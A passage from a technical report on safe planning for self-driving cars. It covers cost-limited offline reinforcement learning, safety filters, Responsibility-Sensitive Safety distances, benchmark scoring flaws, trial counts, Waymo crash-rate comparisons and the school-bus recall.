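| Cloning safe drives only | 12.79 | 47% | 9.44 | 12% |
| BEAR with a cost limit | 4.46 | 72% | 7.86 | 32% |
| BCQ with a cost limit | 0.89 | 79% | 6.22 | 39% |
| CPQ | 1.05 | 0% | 0.71 | 0% |
| FUSION | 0.52 | 90% | 0.90 | 82% |

BCQ met the limit in traffic like that in its training data but exceeded it sixfold in denser traffic, so a limit learned in one set of conditions may not hold in another. CPQ, which penalises actions with a high safety cost during training, barely left its starting position. Its low safety cost in denser traffic shows why safety figures need to be reported with progress figures.

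FUSION had a low cost and a high success rate in both tests. The second addition seems to matter most for safety, because without it the cost in denser traffic rose from 0.90 to 5.60 and success fell from 82% to 8%. But the tests used only a simple simulator, and researchers have since tested other planners in more demanding ones. Wang and colleagues' 2025 method limits the probability of a collision instead of the average cost.

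### What a limit on average cost allows

In FUSION's tests, a planner that crashed in every drive but never sped would have had an average cost of 1 and met the limit. Lin and colleagues note that a cost below 1 means a drive had no collision and stayed on the road, but this holds only for a single drive, not for an average. In denser traffic, FUSION's average cost was 0.90 even though its failure rate was 18%, and some of those failures may have been crashes.

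Many small violations can produce the same average penalty as a few severe ones. Suppose a crash has a penalty of 100 and slight speeding has a penalty of 1. A planner that speeds slightly in every drive has the same average as one that crashes once in 100 drives and otherwise drives perfectly. The average can also hide a dangerous kind of scene, because safe driving on open roads offsets crashes at junctions.

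A limit on the average does give some protection against large costs. If costs are never negative, the probability of a cost of at least $c$ is

$$P(\text{cost} \ge c) \le \frac{\kappa}{c}.$$

If the limit on average cost per drive is 1 and a crash has a cost of 1,000, at most one drive in 1,000 can include a crash. With a crash cost of 1, the same limit would allow a crash on every drive. Engineers who use a cost limit should therefore give crashes a far higher cost than speeding, or set a separate limit for each. Even then, the bound on crashes applies to the true average cost, which is hard to estimate from logs with almost no crashes.

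### A separate check with a stopping plan

None of these settings guarantees that a particular plan is safe. Many systems therefore add a safety filter, a separate program that checks each plan against explicit rules. As Nyberg and colleagues explain, the filter may test for collisions under worst-case assumptions about other road users or simply require certain distances. If the plan fails the check, the filter replaces it with a fallback, usually a plan to stop.

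A common design never lets the car enter a position from which it can't stop safely. In each cycle it does the following:

1. The learned planner proposes a path.
2. The filter takes the part the car will drive before the next cycle and adds a full stop at the end of it.
3. If the combined path is safe, the car drives the first part and stores the stop as its fallback.
4. If not, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle.

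Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, replans every 0.2 seconds and can brake at 4 m/s², with a stopped vehicle 16 metres ahead. It would drive 2 metres before the next cycle and then need 12.5 metres to stop, so the plan needs 14.5 metres in total and the filter accepts it. In the next cycle, the vehicle is 14 metres ahead and continuing would again need 14.5 metres, so the filter rejects the new plan and uses the stored stop, which leaves the car 1.5 metres short of the vehicle.

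In this example, no mistake by the learned planner can cause a collision. But the filter may intervene late and abruptly if the planner doesn't account for the filter, as in the hill-crest simulation by Nyberg's team.

Engineers who train on drives recorded with a safety filter running need to log the action the car carried out. If they log the rejected proposal instead, the critic will associate a dangerous action with the good outcome of the emergency stop.

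Stopping can be an unsafe fallback, because the car may block an ambulance or a railway crossing, or stop just after a bend where drivers behind can't see it. A better fallback is to pull over where possible and stop in the lane only as a last resort.

### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The filter's rules have to be strict enough to prevent collisions without making driving impossible. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They point out that no car can rule out every crash. For example, a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can't escape if another car swerves into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

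RSS formalises five rules: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if that won't cause another. For the first rule, the minimum gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at most at $a$ during the response time and then brakes at least at $b_r$, while the front car brakes at most at $b_f$.

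Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.5 + 0.25 metres while responding, by which time it is travelling at 16 m/s. It needs another 256 / 8 = 32 metres to stop. The front car stops in 225 / 16 ≈ 14.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore

$$7.5 + 0.25 + 32 - 14.1 \approx 25.7 \text{ metres},$$

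or about 1.7 seconds of driving.

When the gap becomes too small, the car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may take up to 0.5 seconds to respond, and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is inductive. The car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, the response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to the distance rules for cars travelling in the same and in opposite directions, but treats the two situations separately.

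RSS also takes little computation. The filter can check each neighbouring car separately and apply the strictest limit on acceleration. If one car allows an acceleration of 1 m/s² and another requires braking at 4 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s². Applying the strictest limit works because RSS has no rule requiring a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. Such a rule could conflict with braking for the car ahead. However, obeying the distance rule does little to prevent the rear-end crashes in the Cruise and Zoox investigations. Avoiding those requires smooth braking and attention to the vehicle behind.

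The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them from the example.

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 25.7 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 51.2 m |

These assumptions also affect how cautious the car is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set them, because the assumptions define what a driver may reasonably expect of others. A car that required 25.7 metres both ahead and behind after changing lane would need a gap of about 56 metres, including its own length. If the cars in the next lane leave 30 metres between them, it has the freezing robot problem again and can't merge unless another driver makes room.

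### Learned planners with rule-based correction

Reddy and colleagues list nuPlan scores for hard scenarios with reactive traffic. A diffusion planner with rule-based refinement scored nearly 13 points higher than a diffusion planner alone and nearly 7 points higher than PDM-Closed, which is purely rule-based. This suggests that the network proposes useful paths and the rules remove many of its mistakes.

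Some of that gain may be specific to the benchmark, because the rules favour much the same things as nuPlan's score, including progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. Refinement improves or replaces ordinary plans, whereas a safety filter acts only when a plan breaks a rule. The comparison is good evidence for combining learning with rules, but weak evidence about how many crashes a filter would prevent on the road.

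A learned monitor is a poor substitute for explicit rules if it can't tell safe plans from unsafe ones. The calibrated vision-language models that Marques and colleagues tested rejected about half of the safe paths, so a car that stopped at every rejection would make little progress.

### What the check relies on

The filter can only check a plan against road users the car has detected. Alpamayo often planned to drive into obstacles that its own network had detected, and a filter that receives those detections should catch such mistakes. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, however, the planner and the filter both treat the space as empty, and the filter approves the plan.

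Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent systems that can each detect any object. If each system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss one pedestrian in a million. But heavy rain or an unusual posture may cause both to miss the same pedestrian. If one system misses half of the pedestrians that the other misses, both miss one pedestrian in 2,000.

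The guarantee also depends on other people behaving as the rules assume. If the gap is 25.7 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap could be 2.8 metres too short. It may also be too short if worn tyres or ice prevent the rear car from braking at 4 m/s².

In Santa Monica, a filter that checked only for visible road users would not have slowed the car before the girl emerged. To slow the car earlier, it would have needed to account for a child who might be hidden between the queuing cars, for instance by using reachable sets. Engineers would then have had to decide how fast that child might run, and therefore how slowly the car should pass.

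## Testing the planner in simulation and on the road

A planner can have a sensible caution setting and a safety filter and still drive badly, so engineers have to test it. They usually start with tests that need only recordings, then move to simulators, test tracks and finally public roads. The later tests cost more, but they depend less on assumptions about how traffic behaves.

### Comparing plans with logged paths

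Open-loop testing takes the least computation. Engineers give the planner a recorded scene and measure the distance between its path and the one the human drove. The car never carries out the plan, so the next scene also comes from the recording. This test quickly identifies a planner whose paths make no sense.

But distance from the human's path is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a cyclist is riding just to the right of the ego vehicle. A path one metre to the left of the human's and a path one metre to the right have the same error, but only the second hits the cyclist. Averaging over scenes also hides rare, large errors, because most driving is uneventful. A planner that is 0.1 metres off in each of 1,000 scenes has an average error of 0.1 metres. One that is 0.05 metres off in 998 scenes and 10 metres off in the other two has an average error of only 0.07 metres.

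Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, measured how well such errors predict closed-loop results. They tested 82 versions of the TransFuser planner that differed in network, inputs and amount of training. Each version drove the Longest6 routes in CARLA, and the team correlated the versions' driving scores with their errors on recorded data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the error predicts the score perfectly.

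| Offline measure | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Share of actions in the wrong broad category, such as left instead of straight | 0.22 |
| Share of actions more than 10% away from the expert's | 0.56 |
| Error weighted by uncertainty, using dropout | 0.69 |
| Error weighted by uncertainty, using an ensemble | 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.22 explains about 5% of the variation in driving scores, and a correlation of 0.69 explains about 48%. The first two measures had looked promising in an earlier study by Codevilla's team, but that study used simple towns, and the network controlled only the steering.

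The uncertainty-weighted error gives most weight to mistakes in scenes where the network's own predictions vary, so a planner that is confidently wrong could get a good result. The team partly addressed this by taking the weights from one fixed network for all the planners, which gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.73.

These correlations probably overstate how useful the measure is for choosing between good planners. The team created some of the 82 versions by randomly switching off 10% to 30% of a network while it drove, and it is easier to tell a damaged planner from a working one than to rank two working ones. In tests with small robot cars, the weighted error predicted results best in short staged scenes. On longer routes, the plain error predicted the driving score better. Open-loop error is a reasonable way to reject bad planners before simulation, but it is weak evidence that one good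 planner is better than another.

### Estimating a planner's return from the logs

Off-policy evaluation uses recorded driving to estimate the return a new policy would earn. The simplest version reweights the logged drives:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right) G^{(i)}.$$

Here $G^{(i)}$ is the return of logged drive $i$. A drive gets more weight if the new policy $\pi$ is more likely than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ to take the logged actions.

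The weights become extreme over long drives. Suppose a planner always picks the same manoeuvre in a given scene, and it agrees with the logged driver at 95% of decisions. Over the 100 decisions in a ten-second drive, it agrees every time in only about 0.6% of drives. About 59 out of 10,000 drives therefore have nonzero weight, and few of those will contain hard scenes.

Engineers can instead train a separate critic on all the data to estimate the policy's value. But the critic's estimates are unreliable for actions the drivers didn't take, and neither method can show outcomes that aren't in the log. Lee and colleagues considered off-policy evaluation too unreliable for driving and tested their planners only in a simulator.

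Reweighting is still useful as a check on the data. If almost no logged drives match the new planner's choices at left turns, the log contains little evidence about how the planner would perform on them.

### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

A closed-loop simulator carries out the planner's actions, so it can reveal problems that open-loop tests miss, such as drifting out of the lane or never restarting after a stop. The result depends on how the other simulated road users behave.

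The nuPlan scores that Selim and colleagues list for four earlier planners, all without rule-based refinement, show how much this matters.

| Planner | Hard, replayed | Hard, reactive | Random, replayed | Random, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 69.7 | 61.6 | 85.6 | 79.6 |
| PLUTO | 70.0 | 59.7 | 89.9 | 78.6 |
| Diffusion Planner | 76.0 | 69.2 | 89.2 | 82.9 |
| Flow Planner | 76.5 | 70.4 | 89.9 | 82.9 |

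On the random scenes, PLUTO beats PlanTF by about 4 points in replayed traffic and trails it by 1 point in reactive traffic. The 1-point difference could be noise, but PLUTO clearly loses its lead in reactive traffic.

All four planners lose between 6 and 11 points when the traffic reacts, even though reactive cars can brake to avoid a collision. One likely reason is that these planners learned to imitate human paths, and replayed traffic moves exactly as it did around the human driver. Reactive cars follow a simple rule, so they soon produce scenes that differ from the training data.

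Neither kind of traffic is realistic. As with UMBRELLA and the Waymax policy, replayed cars can hit a planner that did nothing wrong, while cars that always yield can hide dangerous driving by the planner. Both tests are worth running, followed by a review of the collisions to see which problem occurred.

### How a benchmark score hides collisions

nuPlan scores each scene by multiplying pass-or-fail checks by a weighted average:

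$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_j m_j\Big) \times \frac{5\,p + 5\,c + 4\,l + 2\,f}{16}.$$

The checks $m_j$ cover leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic, failing to make progress and collisions that are the planner's fault. Hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian sets the scene's score to zero. The average combines progress compared with the human driver ($p$), time to collision ($c$), keeping to the speed limit ($l$) and comfort ($f$). The benchmark then averages the scores over all scenes and multiplies by 100.

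Suppose one planner causes a collision in 5 of 100 scenes, scoring zero in those and 96 in the rest, for an average of 91.2. A second planner drives more slowly but never collides, and scores 91.2 in every scene. Their benchmark scores are equal, although most people would much rather ride with the second. ICDP's score of 91.3 on the general set is consistent with zeros in anywhere from none to almost 9% of the scenes.

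The CARLA driving score, as Aich and colleagues define it, is

$$DS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i,$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completed and $P_i$ is a penalty that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. In the widely used version of the benchmark, hitting a pedestrian multiplies $P_i$ by 0.5 and hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6. A car that completes its route and hits one pedestrian scores 50. So does a car that drives faultlessly and stops for good halfway.

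Researchers can avoid this by reporting collisions separately from progress, with a count for each kind of road user. Many papers give only the combined score, so readers can't work out how many collisions there were.

### Hidden road users, unfamiliar scenes and staged hazards

A benchmark also can't penalise a planner for dangers that its scenes don't contain. nuPlan's scenes come from recordings, so they include only road users that the recording car's sensors detected. If a child stayed hidden behind a parked van throughout the recording, the simulation leaves the child out, and a planner can pass the van at full speed without losing points.

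| Benchmark | Hidden road users | Unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | No dedicated test | No, the scenes come from the same four cities as the training data |
| InterPlan | No dedicated test | Yes, with jaywalkers, accident sites and roadworks |
| NoCrash | No dedicated test | Yes, with a new town and new weather |
| Bench2Drive | Some, such as pedestrians stepping out from between parked cars | Few, because planners usually train on the same kinds of scenario |
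| NeuroNCAP | No, the hazards are in view | Yes, with staged near-collisions |

In most of the experiments on hidden road users covered earlier, each team built its own scenes, such as the parked truck in CARLA. This makes it hard to compare methods from different papers.

Staging a hazard lets engineers test in an afternoon a situation that might take years to occur on the road. To turn the result into a crash rate, they also need to know how often the hazard occurs, which is often a guess. Suppose they stage a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the planner hits the pedestrian in 1 of 50 runs. If pedestrians step out like this once in 100,000 miles, that implies one such collision in 5 million miles. If they step out ten times as often near schools, the same failure rate implies one in 500,000 miles there.

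*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the open-source system Autoware in simulation and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Autoware had 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested. It crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate, and the tests uncovered previously unknown unsafe scenarios. These results apply to the whole system, not just its planner. They also show that simulated or staged tests can reveal that a system is very unsafe long before it carries passengers.

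A track test adds real brakes, tyres, sensors and delays, which matter because a guarantee can fail if the car takes longer to stop than the model predicts. This may have happened to the planner based on reachable sets. But a track has few road users, and the people on it know they are in a test. Engineers can use it to check whether the car stops for a dummy that slides out from behind a van, but not whether it copes with an impatient driver at a busy junction. They also need to repeat each run and publish the failure rate, which was not reported for ICDP's truck trials.

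### How many trials are enough

Many of the comparisons in this field rest on too few trials. In UMBRELLA's left turn from unfamiliar starts, the standard version succeeded in 13 of 30 scenarios and the pessimistic version in 16. The difference is 10 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval for it is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.57}{30} + \frac{0.53 \times 0.47}{30}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.25.$$

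The data are therefore compatible with anything from pessimism lowering the success rate by 15 points to raising it by 35. If the success rates stayed the same, the researchers would need to test each planner on just over 190 scenarios for the interval to exclude zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, they would need about 390 scenarios per planner.

Running both planners in the same scenes can help, because some scenes are easy or hard for both. The comparison then depends only on the scenes where one planner succeeds and the other fails. In the best case for the pessimistic planner, there would be three such scenes and it would win all three. But if the planners were equally good, one or the other would still win all three a quarter of the time.

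A test without any failures also leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 50 runs without a collision, the collision rate could still be about 6%, and after 1,000 it could still be about 0.3%.

Fatal crashes are much rarer. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate in the US at about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 214 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.4, or about 273 million to show that it is below 1.1. One fatal crash would raise these distances by more than half, because the factor of 3 becomes about 4.7.

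No developer can test every software version over distances like these. Engineers can count less serious events, such as injury crashes, because these happen far more often. But a fleet could cut minor crashes without cutting fatal ones by the same proportion, so data on minor crashes is only indirect evidence about fatal ones.

### Crash rates of driverless fleets

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance would be only just enough to show a fatal crash rate at the low end of the human range. The company's published results count deaths and serious injuries together, and show about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the count could easily have been several higher or lower by chance, but even 9 would be about 85% below the human figure.

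Several comparisons with human drivers are now available, and they use different groups. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for passenger vehicles in the same cities. Its benchmark adjusts for the areas where its cars drive and excludes freeways. Teoh and colleagues also used human drivers in the same areas, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gives their overall figure. A third comparison uses insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises it.

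| Outcome | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | Average drivers in the same cities | −82% |
| Police-reportable crashes, 2021 to 2024 | Drivers in the same areas and years | −68% |
| Injury claims | All insured drivers | −92% |
| Injury claims | Drivers of the newest vehicles | −90% |

The last row is evidence against the common objection that Waymo's cars do better only because they are new and have modern safety equipment. Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone. That average is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes the fleet prevents, but doing better than it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful, sober driver.

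Part of the 82% reduction comes from a correction for human crashes that never reach the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury rate accordingly. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower.

Empty cars also affect the result. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside, and an empty car has no passengers to injure. In one comparison, people were injured in 28% of all driverless crashes but in 44% of those with an occupied car. If the 44% share applied to all of Waymo's crashes, its injury rate would rise to about 1.04 per million miles, still about 59% below the lower human rate. This is a rough check, because the two sources cover different crashes and years, but it suggests that these two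 factors don't explain most of the gap.

Jang's main analysis compares the types of crash instead of the number per mile, so it can include operators that don't publish their mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, as in the left turn, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. In serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. Abrupt braking could make that ratio look better than it should, because it causes others to hit the car from behind.

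The left-turn result is less certain than the rear-end one. A language model classified the crashes from operators' written descriptions, and the crash types it assigned matched the available structured data only 74% of the time. Those data couldn't confirm its accuracy for left turns. Even if left-turn crashes make up a smaller share of all crashes, that doesn't prove they happen less often per mile, although Waymo's lower crash rate at intersections suggests they do.

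Nearly all of this evidence is about Waymo, so the results may not hold for other fleets. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of driverless operation, Waymo was involved in 455 of 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024. Under the looser one, its share was 79%.

Crash records also don't show whether offline reinforcement learning makes cars safer, because they measure a complete system of sensors, maps, software and remote staff, and don't record how the operator trained its planner. A deployed planner might use imitation, training in simulation, hand-written rules or a mixture. Without details from the operator, we have no good reason to attribute its record to any one of them.

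### The school-bus recall

Crash records also give limited information about a fleet's newest software, because most of the miles come from older versions. Waymo's problem with school buses began with a software update. US drivers generally must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and stay stopped until children have finished getting on or off.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended. The system could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on while the stop arm was still out.

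A different event, in Atlanta, prompted NHTSA's first investigation. NHTSA says a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its left side, close to children getting off.

Waymo identified the prediction fault in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, "following successful validation". The recall report gives no details of that validation. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

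NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a further violation in Austin on January 12, 2026. The Waymo car correctly stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The planner had followed the worker's answer, so testing the planner alone would not have caught this failure.

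In its November 2026 recall query, which covers 2,895 vehicles, NHTSA is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the fix. The Austin school district documented 19 violations in all, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six.

The fix may still have lowered the rate of incidents. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the fix, and the period after it was much longer, so more incidents could occur even at a lower rate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. But the later incidents show that the update didn't solve the whole problem.

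Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident, and School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations in one school year, most of them by human drivers. To compare Waymo with those drivers, investigators would need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered.

A fix needs its own test, and a few successful runs aren't enough. A car that wrongly passes one stopped school bus in 100 would still get through ten test encounters without a violation about 90% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation. They can run most of these in simulation if the simulated buses and traffic reproduce the conditions that caused the fault.

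Those tests should vary the direction of approach, the road layout, the traffic and the type of bus. Some should include the remote worker giving correct, wrong and delayed answers. Engineers should also repeat the school-bus tests after every update, because the original fault came from a change to prediction, not to the rules for buses.

An operator can limit where its cars drive while it waits for test results. Waymo did this in 2026 after problems in construction zones. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, began installing an update on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25.
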